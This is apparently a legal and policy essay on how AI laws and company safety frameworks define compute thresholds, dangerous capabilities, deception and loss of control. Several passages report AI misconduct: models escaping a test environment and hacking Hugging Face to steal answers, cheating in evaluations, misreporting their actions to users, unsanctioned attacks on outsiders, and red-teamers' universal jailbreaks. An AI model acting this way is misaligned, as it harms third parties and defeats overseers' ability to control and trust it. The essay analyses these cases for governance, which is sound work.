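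Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If Epoch AI's projection is right, even that threshold now covers too many models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. The Commission has been more flexible with its own test for general-purpose models, raising the compute figure from 10^22 in its draft to 10^23 in the final guidelines, as Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes.

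### Computation after training

A model answers questions through inference, which uses compute without changing the weights. Recent models often produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which can improve the result considerably. At two operations per parameter per token, the dense model needs about 10^15 operations for a 1,000-token answer and 10^17 for one with 100,000 tokens of reasoning. Its training compute is the same in both cases.

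Training compute now gives less information about what a model can do. According to Epoch AI, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of the total when EU legislators drafted the AI Act. Later training has since taken a larger share, and models gain further abilities from reasoning during use, which uses compute that the training total doesn't count. Erben and colleagues consider inference by customers outside the scope of thresholds for developers. That fits the wording of both laws, since neither engineers nor general readers would normally say that a model is training when it answers a customer.

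The distinction is harder to draw when a developer reuses the answers. Suppose the dense model performs 10^25 operations to generate 10^13 tokens for customers, and the developer later trains a new model on the best of them. The European Commission counts the operations used to generate private synthetic data, which suggests that these should count toward the new model's total. But Recital 111 covers activities "intended to enhance" a model's capabilities, and these operations were intended to serve customers. The Commission has no specific rule for data with two purposes. Under SB 53, the question would be whether the developer trained the new model "using" computing power that it had originally devoted to serving customers.

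### Is compute an objective term?

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, argue that training compute is currently the most suitable measure for deciding which models need regulatory attention. Among its advantages, they say, is that developers can quantify it and measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. None of this requires the stronger claim that compute needs no interpretation. A single model shows why that claim fails, using the dense model and the other figures above:

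| What the developer includes | Running total |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| Weight updates in reinforcement learning | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| The model's attempts in reinforcement learning | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Private synthetic data, including rejected samples | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| Pre-training arithmetic repeated to save memory | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Abandoned runs | 1.9 × 10^26 |

Engineers with complete logs could agree on every line of this table and still disagree about which lines to count. The total is 1.3 × 10^26 under the Commission's rules and at least 1.1 × 10^26 under the most natural reading of SB 53, where it is disputed whether synthetic data counts.

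For these items, the choice of rule roughly doubles the total, so it matters mainly for models whose pre-training falls a little short of the threshold. A developer that wants to avoid the law has a reason to stop pre-training there. The choice matters more for distillation and merging, where it can change the total by a factor of ten or more.

Specialist knowledge is also valuable for the parts of the measure that engineers consider settled, because lawyers and policy analysts misread some of them. A law-firm summary, Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, defines training compute as a number of operations "per second", which is a speed rather than a total. Brookings described SB 53's threshold as several orders of magnitude above current models, although Grok 3 had already passed it.

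Outsiders could check a developer's compute figure against data centre records, which can set an upper limit on a training run, but they rarely have those records. SB 53 does not require a developer that puts its model at 9 × 10^25 operations to publish a report on it or the method behind the figure. A critic who believes the total is 1.1 × 10^26 may be unable to tell whether they and the developer disagree about the facts or about what to count.

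## How dangerous capabilities are tested and what the legal phrases mean

Training compute is only a rough indicator of what a model can do, so several laws also describe the abilities that worry legislators, in phrases such as "expert-level assistance". Finding out whether a model fits that phrase takes an experiment, and the people running it have to decide who uses the model, with which tools, for how long, and compared with what. General readers may think they can apply the phrase without help because it contains no technical words.

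### The phrases in the laws

The main definition in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) listed, as one example of a dangerous ability, "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. To test whether a model lowers that barrier, an evaluator needs a baseline for what non-experts can do without it. The order did not specify whether those non-experts would have a library, a search engine or an older chatbot, and it did not define "non-experts" or "substantially".

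SB 53's phrase "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing such a weapon concerns the quality of the help, so applying it can lead to a different conclusion. Suppose 5 per cent of novices complete a set of laboratory tasks with only the internet, and 15 per cent complete them with a model as well. Tripling the success rate is good evidence that the model lowered the barrier. The developer could still argue that the help wasn't expert-level, since 85 per cent of the novices failed. The state could answer that "expert-level" describes the advice, and that novices can fail even with expert advice. The state's reading fits the grammar better. Under that reading, a court would need experts' grades for the model's advice instead of a count of successful novices.

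SB 53 provides a partial baseline for comparison. The text in AGORA excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse its model on the grounds that competitors' chatbots give the same advice. This restriction matters more each year, because if evaluators compared each new model only with the one before, they might never find a substantial difference, even while novices' success rate climbed from 5 to 60 per cent.

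Under SB 53, expert-level assistance creates a "catastrophic risk" only if there is also a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A capability test can therefore supply only part of the proof. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualties and the assistance as alternatives, which would make the law much broader. An earlier draft defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, but legislators merged that definition into "catastrophic risk", according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

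The EU AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, and the definition doesn't mention danger. The code of practice names four dangers as systemic risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the code as well as the state laws, describes loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

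### How evaluators give the phrases content

The cheapest method is a benchmark. In cybersecurity this is often a "capture the flag" exercise, where the model must find text hidden in deliberately vulnerable software. GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on one such benchmark, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent a few months later, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. These puzzles are short and unrealistic, and they rarely include anyone watching for an intruder. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) gives these limits as reasons the UK government's AI Security Institute moved to simulated networks.

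The AI Security Institute also measures "time horizons", the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The institute calls such figures inexact predictors, because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and complete others that people find hard.

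Evaluators use "expert-level" differently from SB 53. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that a model completed an "expert level" cyber task, meaning one that requires up to ten years of experience. The term describes the task there, whereas SB 53 applies it to the assistance a model provides. A model could complete such a task alone and still be poor at explaining it to a novice.

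Trials that compare people with and without a model come closest to measuring what the executive order's phrase describes. In a trial OpenAI published in January 2024, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about creating a biological threat. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

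Written answers may be a poor guide to laboratory work. In mid-2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted real laboratory tasks. Of those with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but not significantly. In a pooled estimate, success was 1.4 times as likely with a model, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. That range includes both a slight hindrance and a large benefit, so the trial could not settle whether the models lowered the barrier "substantially".

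The UK government was more definite in its December 2025 announcement, which described models as helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. Differences in the tasks and in the support people received may explain why the findings differ. Neither finding reliably shows what the much stronger models of late 2026 can do.

Expert red-teaming is less standardised. The executive order defined it as structured testing to find flaws, but in practice the term covers two activities. Some experts probe what a model knows about their field, while others attack its safeguards, looking for a "universal jailbreak", a general way round the safety rules. According to the government's announcement, the institute's testers took minutes to find one for one generation of models and several hours for a later one. They got past the safeguards of every system they tried. When a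 company reports "extensive red-teaming", the reader can't tell whether it tested its model's knowledge, its safeguards or both.

### The December 2026 network test

Evaluators use simulated networks, which they call cyber ranges, to test whether a model can carry out a whole series of steps by itself. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the best recent example, Zero Energy. Its predecessor, The Last Ones, simulated a small, weakly defended company network. Zero Energy has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way to break in.

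The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details. Evaluators gave them a single goal, administrative control of the research department's Windows systems, and no further help. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported these results:

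| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that the model is reliable on this network. A model that succeeded less than 78 per cent of the time would have had under a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all twelve runs. But the runs are much weaker evidence of how often the model would succeed on other networks, which would be better tested by one run on each of twelve networks.

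The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team. The evaluators had also disabled a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it worked badly in the simulation. A setup error let the models reach internal systems that should have been accessible only through hacking. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes the institute as calling this a position of "assumed compromise".

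The institute nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This makes sense for the models' capabilities, since a bigger budget, better tools or a human guide might get more out of them. But the findings don't set a minimum for the models' success against real companies, many of which have people watching for intruders. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh warns against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He also considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

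The same progress can look gradual or sudden depending on how a test is designed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 cyber challenges on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol scored nothing and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. A test with one final goal gives no credit for partial progress, so a model that improves steadily can seem to acquire the ability suddenly.

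### How the set-up changes the answer

The AI Security Institute's time-horizon estimates used a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Its quickest run cost an estimated $50, or roughly 22 million tokens if the price per token was the same as in the median run. The model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, but under the 2.5-million limit it would almost certainly have scored zero. The institute has found more generally that raising compute limits changes both the measured capability and how fast frontier models appear to improve.

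The same token budget can also cost very different amounts on different models. According to The Decoder, 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 but $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could therefore run the cheaper model 71 times. If each attempt independently had a 3 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 88 per cent. An evaluator who ran each model once would probably conclude that the cheaper model couldn't do the task.

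These choices directly affect the AI Act, because its definition refers to capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models. A provider arguing that its model falls short of the leaders could run it on a small budget and compare the result with a record someone else set on a large one. The comparison would be meaningful only if the budgets and tools matched, which the definition doesn't require.

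Scores can also be too high because models cheat. The institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer in a file the evaluators left behind hasn't shown that it can do the task. Cheating is harder to define in a hacking test, where looking for other people's mistakes is part of the task. On Zero Energy, the models exploited a mistake the evaluators had made, as a real attacker would have.

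SB 53 leaves large developers to define their own thresholds and assess their own models against them, but does not specify how hard they must try to elicit dangerous capabilities. This gives them a reason to make less effort. OpenAI has less room to do this because, in its published framework, it treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. It would have trouble arguing in court that its own failure to elicit a capability proved the model lacked it.

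### Whether a model "can" do something

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), an article for general readers, answers yes, "in a test setting", but adds that the result doesn't show that users of the public version could break into a real company with it. This answer separates what the model can do from what a customer can do with the product. Evaluators usually mean the former when they say a model can do something, which is why they switch the safeguards off.

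| The model does the task only... | Likely ordinary reading of "can" | Usual reading among evaluators | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| with safeguards off | The public product can't | It can | Counted expressly |
| after cheap further training | It can't yet, but someone could change that | It can, when the question is misuse | Counted if the modification was easy |
| with a large token budget | It can, at a price | It can, at the stated budget | No rule |
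| once in 70 attempts | Depends on the stakes | It has a success rate of about 1.4 per cent | No rule |
| with an expert guiding it | The expert can, with its help | It assists, but not autonomously | No rule on autonomy |

The ordinary readings in the table are estimates because none of the reader experiments described earlier covered this word. The order settled the reading in the most important row by adding that models met its definition even if their developers supplied them with technical safeguards.

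SB 53 has no such sentence, but its structure leads to the same result. A large developer must describe how it assesses whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and then how it applies safeguards based on that assessment. If the assessment included the safeguards, they could make the model look harmless, and the developer would then have no reason to keep them. Evaluators avoid this problem by reading "capabilities" as what the model can do without safeguards.

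Safeguards matter for the later question of how large the risk is. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that tried to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59 per cent of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI may notice the account making them, but it shows why a high refusal rate doesn't remove the ability.

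The ordinary reading is more appropriate when a company addresses customers. Suppose a developer advertises that its model "cannot help anyone attack a network", relying on refusals that users regularly get round. The public would take this as a promise about the product they can use, so the statement would be misleading on the ordinary reading and false on the evaluators' reading. If the safeguards held, the statement would be false only on the evaluators' reading, and it would be odd to punish a company for a meaning its customers never had in mind.

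Heavy elicitation, unlike switching off safeguards, can blur the line between revealing an ability and creating it. An evaluator who spends months training a model on hacking exercises may have taught it to hack. The word "easily" in the order put a limit on this, and a court reading SB 53 could find a similar limit in "foreseeable". The relevant comparison would be with the resources a real attacker would have. Almost any attacker could pay $168, but if the same result took $10 million and a team of engineers, it would still matter for a hostile state but not for a lone criminal.

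Two other words in this field mislead outsiders. The AI Security Institute describes its ranges as testing "end-to-end" attacks, but its attack chains begin once the attacker already has access to the network. A general reader would probably expect the term to include gaining that access. "Hardened" refers to a system that its owners have configured to leave few weaknesses, whether or not anyone is actively defending it. Both words appear in OpenAI's definition of its highest cyber level. The institute thought Zero Energy supported OpenAI's view that the two Astra models had reached that level, but a general reader who took the two words literally could reasonably have doubted that.

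### How developers define their levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, and rates them as High or Critical. The Frontier Governance Framework uses numbered tiers and covers a partly different list of risks. Its Tier 3 for cyber offence closely matches OpenAI's definition of Critical in its Astra assessment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) takes a different approach. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains what the policy's thresholds trigger. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

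| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic, as GovAI describes it | Google DeepMind, September 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tier 2: meaningful help to novices. Tier 3: help to an expert with a novel threat, or a full production cycle without people | Threshold with a minimum set of protections | Help that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cyberattacks | Tier 2: automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Tier 3: novel attacks on hardened ones from a general goal, or previously unknown flaws in many critical systems | No threshold among those described | Help that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
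| Loss of control | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | Threshold for high-stakes sabotage | Exploratory approach |
| Manipulation | No working tiers yet | No threshold among those described | A level for harmful manipulation |

The companies' levels don't match closely enough to treat one company's level as equal to another's. OpenAI's tiers describe what a model could do, while Google DeepMind's levels depend on how much harm would follow. Two evaluators with identical test results could assign a model to different levels if one of them thought few people would ever misuse it.

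OpenAI's definition of Tier 2 for biology also depends heavily on its comparison group. It measures help relative to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, so it fits SB 53's exclusion for information from sources other than foundation models. But it defines a novice as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". A general reader would take the word to include people with no training, and a trial that recruited them could find no effect even where OpenAI's novices would have benefited.

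The laws also name dangers for which public tests barely exist. SB 53 covers nuclear weapons, but OpenAI writes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The EU code covers harmful manipulation, but OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand. A court would have no established evaluation practice to follow for either subject.

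Companies revise their own wording, sometimes because specialists didn't understand it. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified its threshold for AI research, which concerns AI doubling the rate of progress, after readers pointed out that the wording could be clearer. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In December 2025, OpenAI had explained that "high" cyber capability includes models that "meaningfully assist" with stealthy intrusions. A model that helps skilled intruders without automating their work would meet that description but would not clearly meet Tier 2.

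Practitioners agree more about how to read a result. OpenAI and the institute both treat measured ability as a lower bound. OpenAI also treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule out that the model has done so, and it first described Astra in those terms. Anthropic did much the same in May 2025, when it applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. Among these specialists, a rating can therefore be a precaution, even though a general reader would take it as a finding. A court has good grounds to follow this usage because the frameworks explain it openly, but it has no comparable usage to follow in deciding where "substantial" help or "expert-level" assistance begins.

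### Deception, control and intent

Words about a model's state of mind raise a different difficulty, because legal consequences can depend on intent, while evaluators mostly observe behaviour. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because tests showed more "deception". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's explanation that the model wasn't always honest with users about which actions it had taken. An evaluator can establish that by comparing the model's report with the log of its actions. A lawyer suing a person for fraud would also have to prove that the person knew the statement was false, or didn't care whether it was, and meant someone to rely on it.

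"Deceptive" has a looser sense in other parts of the law. Under US consumer protection rules, a practice can be deceptive because it is likely to mislead reasonable customers, whatever the seller intended. This sense is close to the evaluators' usage and is a better guide to reading SB 53, which refers to a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert" its controls or monitoring. "Techniques" points to conduct. "To subvert" suggests a purpose, but a court could infer one from what the model did, for example if it altered a log just before an inspection.

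OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a model that "verbalizes its intention to cheat" in its chain of thought, the working it writes out before acting. Engineers find this language useful because monitoring software can search for such text. A court should be more careful about treating the text as evidence of purpose, since it may not reflect what produced the behaviour, and its absence proves little. OpenAI's Tier 2 for loss of control includes the ability to evade chain-of-thought monitoring.

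SB 53's remaining conditions exclude much of what evaluators call deception. For a "critical safety incident" of this kind, a model must mislead its developer, subvert controls or monitoring, and show a materially greater catastrophic risk. Suppose a model tells a customer that it ran a set of software tests when it didn't. An evaluator would call this deception, but the model has misled a user rather than the developer, has probably subverted no monitoring, and hasn't shown such a risk.

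The law also requires the deception to occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". In 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute had designed the evaluation to measure hacking ability, so the exclusion wouldn't obviously apply. The deception clause probably still wouldn't cover the incident, because the agents acted against outsiders rather than the developer's controls.

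"Control" and "controls" also need separating. A model that gets past one monitoring filter has evaded a control, in the engineers' sense of a safeguard, but its developer can still shut it down. SB 53 uses the singular in its definition of catastrophic risk, "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and the plural in its clause on deception. The difference suggests that bypassing a single filter doesn't count as evading control under that definition. OpenAI's framework uses the plural when it paraphrases the definition, "evading the controls", so a literal reader could think the company had promised to treat every bypassed filter as a loss of control.

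Tests of whether a model stays within its instructions can also give opposing results. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out more frequent unsanctioned supply-chain attacks than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks tamper with software that others will install. Both results can be accurate, because the tests put the model in different situations. A regulator who reads that a model "stays within its authorised scope" would need to know which situations the developer tested.

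## Disputes over the wording of AI laws and safety frameworks

In 2026, arguments about words like these began to have legal consequences. Two public disputes concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and in two lawsuits over California statutes, courts ruled on when a technical law is too vague to enforce.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the unstated condition

OpenAI first rated a model High for cybersecurity when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. The company wrote in the model's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), that it was "activating the associated safeguards". According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, a High cyber rating is supposed to bring four kinds of protection: tighter security, safeguards against misuse by outsiders, help for defenders, and protection against misalignment when the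 company uses the model heavily in its own work. A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by hiding what it can do.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the fourth protection. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so the omission would also have broken California law. OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was confident it had complied (*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

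OpenAI's defence relied on a note in the system card, which said the company had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that a High cyber rating alone required the misalignment safeguards. Its "intended meaning" was that the safeguards were needed only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability.

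The second condition is missing from both Nolan's account of what a High rating triggers and the definition of High that OpenAI reproduces in the card, which covers a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI promised to make its meaning "more explicit" in later versions, which comes close to admitting that the version in force didn't state that meaning. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which sets out the Midas Project's case, Gallagher writes that Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, came to the same view.

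OpenAI's better argument rests on the purpose of the misalignment safeguards, which is to stop a model from sabotaging its developer's research or copying itself out of the company's control. A model that is good at hacking but loses track of its plan after an hour probably couldn't do either. On that view, the literal reading would require burdensome precautions against something that can't yet happen.

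### Had the model shown long-range autonomy?

Even if a court accepted the second condition, it would have to decide whether the model met it. The evidence in the system card points both ways:

- GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 simulated network attacks at least once in 16 tries, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI took this to suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis and at least 50 million tokens.
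- The security firm Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. In its other tests, runs often ended early because the model asked for hints or gave up, against its instructions.

A general reader would probably call tens of hours of useful work long-range autonomy, but specialists have no agreed threshold for it. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations or threshold for the ability and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of work at a computer's command line. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. Their judgement is evidence about what the model could do, but it can't show what threshold the framework sets if the framework doesn't set one.

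OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to the two conditions. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it did not yet have evidence of the ability. If it had used the first standard for both, it would have had to rule out long-range autonomy with tests it considered inadequate, and the safeguards would very likely have applied.

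OpenAI's existing safeguards would not have been enough. The company had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but it reviewed that use only after it happened. OpenAI wrote that this monitoring did not prevent harm in the way an adequate case for internal safeguards would require.

The California Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements about compliance, so it would not help OpenAI if the office brought a case over the missing safeguards.

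### An author's later explanation

In its note, OpenAI says what it meant by its own passage, which is not evidence of specialist usage. The outside specialists whose views are on record read the passage differently, but they are few and some campaign for stricter rules, so their agreement with one another doesn't establish a usage either.

The note's timing also weakens it as evidence. Corning's job plans predated its dispute, but OpenAI published its explanation with the first model for which it made a difference. Documents from 2025 would be much better evidence, such as a draft of the framework that contained the autonomy condition or minutes in which staff applied it. But the exporters in *Lachman* lost because they could not rely on an understanding that outsiders had no means of knowing, and the same objection would apply to these documents.

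Under California contract law, when other methods of interpreting unclear wording fail, a court reads the words against the party who caused the uncertainty. The rule doesn't apply directly to a safety framework, which isn't a contract with the public, but the reason for it does, because OpenAI chose the words and could have corrected them before the release. SB 53 expressly allows a developer to change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. A note in a model's safety report is a poor substitute for changing the framework, because someone who reads only the framework won't see it.

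The explanation is still a legitimate basis for changing the framework. Once OpenAI adds the condition, the new text governs later releases, and critics can argue about whether the rule is good instead of whether it exists.

### "Critical" on a plain reading

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a stronger model that it had not released had broken out of a closed test environment. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

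A model can reach Critical, the framework's top cyber level, in two ways. In Nolan's paraphrase, it can independently find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them, or it can devise and carry out an entirely new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models met that level on "a plain reading" because they had worked alone over a weekend and chained several unknown flaws together. Calvin thought the unreleased model seemed to meet the definition.

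The definition has several parts, and the breach is better evidence for some than for others:

| Part of the definition | Evidence from the breach | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Previously unknown flaws | The models exploited at least one | Little |
| Flaws "of all severity levels" | No public rating of the flaws | Whether the most severe kinds are required |
| Many well-defended systems | The test environment and one company | Whether the models could repeat it widely |
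| An entirely new attack | Several steps joined together | Whether a new combination is a new strategy |
| A general goal only | The models were trying to pass a test | Whether they had more specific instructions |
| No human guidance | They worked alone for days | Little |

Johnston himself pointed out the difficulty with severity. The framework might require an attack that gives deep control of a computer's operating system, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had managed one. The phrase "of all severity levels" also has two readings. It could require exploits across the whole range, from minor to the most serious, or it could mean exploits of any severity. The first reading fits better, since under the second a string of trivial flaws could put a model at the highest level of danger. Security engineers commonly grade flaws from low to critical on a standard scale, so they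 would know what the range is. (A "critical" flaw on that scale is not the same thing as a model with Critical capability, which is an easy confusion for an outsider.)

The second way of reaching Critical doesn't mention severity, and the breach comes closer to meeting it. The main doubt is whether Hugging Face's systems were well defended, which a security specialist would have to judge. So even a "plain reading" of this definition needs expert evidence.

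One of the critics' arguments depended less on plain meaning. In February, OpenAI had rated a model High because it couldn't rule that level out. They said that if OpenAI applied the same caution in July, it had to show why it could rule out Critical after a real break-in. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network similarly said that OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked if this incident didn't cross it.

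OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. In August it announced that it was rewriting the framework, and it later put the two GPT-6 Astra models at its highest cyber level. Neither step settles how it should have rated the July models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on the UK's hardened test network, which is some evidence that High was the right rating for that model, but not evidence about the unreleased one.

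OpenAI had promised that, in response to a Critical rating, it would "halt further development" until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Calvin asked whether OpenAI planned to have such safeguards before continuing. Taken literally, the promise only requires OpenAI to specify the standards, so it could resume work before meeting them. Here the literal reading favours the company, though a reader who had been told that development would stop for safety reasons might fairly feel misled.

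The breach also changed the February dispute. The models had reportedly worked independently for days, and OpenAI already rated GPT-5.6 High for cybersecurity. Johnston argued that OpenAI now had to apply the misalignment safeguards even under its own reading. He seems to be right about the autonomy condition, but the safeguards concern large-scale internal deployment, so OpenAI could still argue that the unreleased model, at least, was being tested and not deployed.

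### Companies as judges of their own rules

Google, like OpenAI, has given its own framework a convenient reading. Gallagher describes a similar dispute over its promise to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. Google first said that its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, and later that it had done additional ones. It's hard to see what "material" could mean if it didn't cover that increase, although a large gain on one reasoning test doesn't show that the model had become more dangerous.

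Numerical rules can also be disputed. The August 2025 framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time. The company said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The score and the limit were clear, so the dispute was over which models the rule covered, much as disputes over a threshold of 10^26 operations are over which operations count.

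People who make these decisions can face strong pressure even when they act honestly. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding those capabilities could have forced the company to slow down. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. His account is a reason for a court to give a company's reading of its own threshold less weight than the same reading from an evaluator with nothing at stake.

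If frameworks are read strictly against the companies that wrote them, those companies can respond by promising less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. A court therefore has to establish which document a company adopted to comply with SB 53 before interpreting its wording. Outsiders easily lose track of which document that is. Nolan's February report, for example, treats OpenAI's commitments as binding under California law, while the July report calls the Preparedness Framework voluntary.

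Gallagher would prefer independent standards like those in US accounting, where a private board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. The policy analyst Dean Ball has defended SB 53's open-ended approach, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to set good standards. Both could be right, since a body of specialists outside the companies could write the definitions instead of legislators. Until one does, each company largely defines the terms in its own framework.

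### The vagueness rule for specialised audiences

A company that brings a vagueness challenge argues that a word has no meaning clear enough to obey, rather than that it has a favourable specialist meaning. The general test, set out in the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), is whether a law gives people of ordinary intelligence a reasonable chance to understand what it prohibits. A law can also fail if it invites arbitrary enforcement.

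The Supreme Court explained how this test applies to technical words in *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926). Oklahoma required contractors on public works to pay at least the "current rate of per diem wages in the locality", and punished them if they didn't. The Court struck the law down because employers in one area paid different wages for the same work, so there was no single current rate, and because nobody could tell how far a "locality" extended. The Court distinguished this law from ones that used words with "a technical or other special meaning, well enough known" to the people they covered. A year earlier it had upheld a New York law against passing off meat as kosher, because people in the meat trade knew well enough what "kosher" meant.

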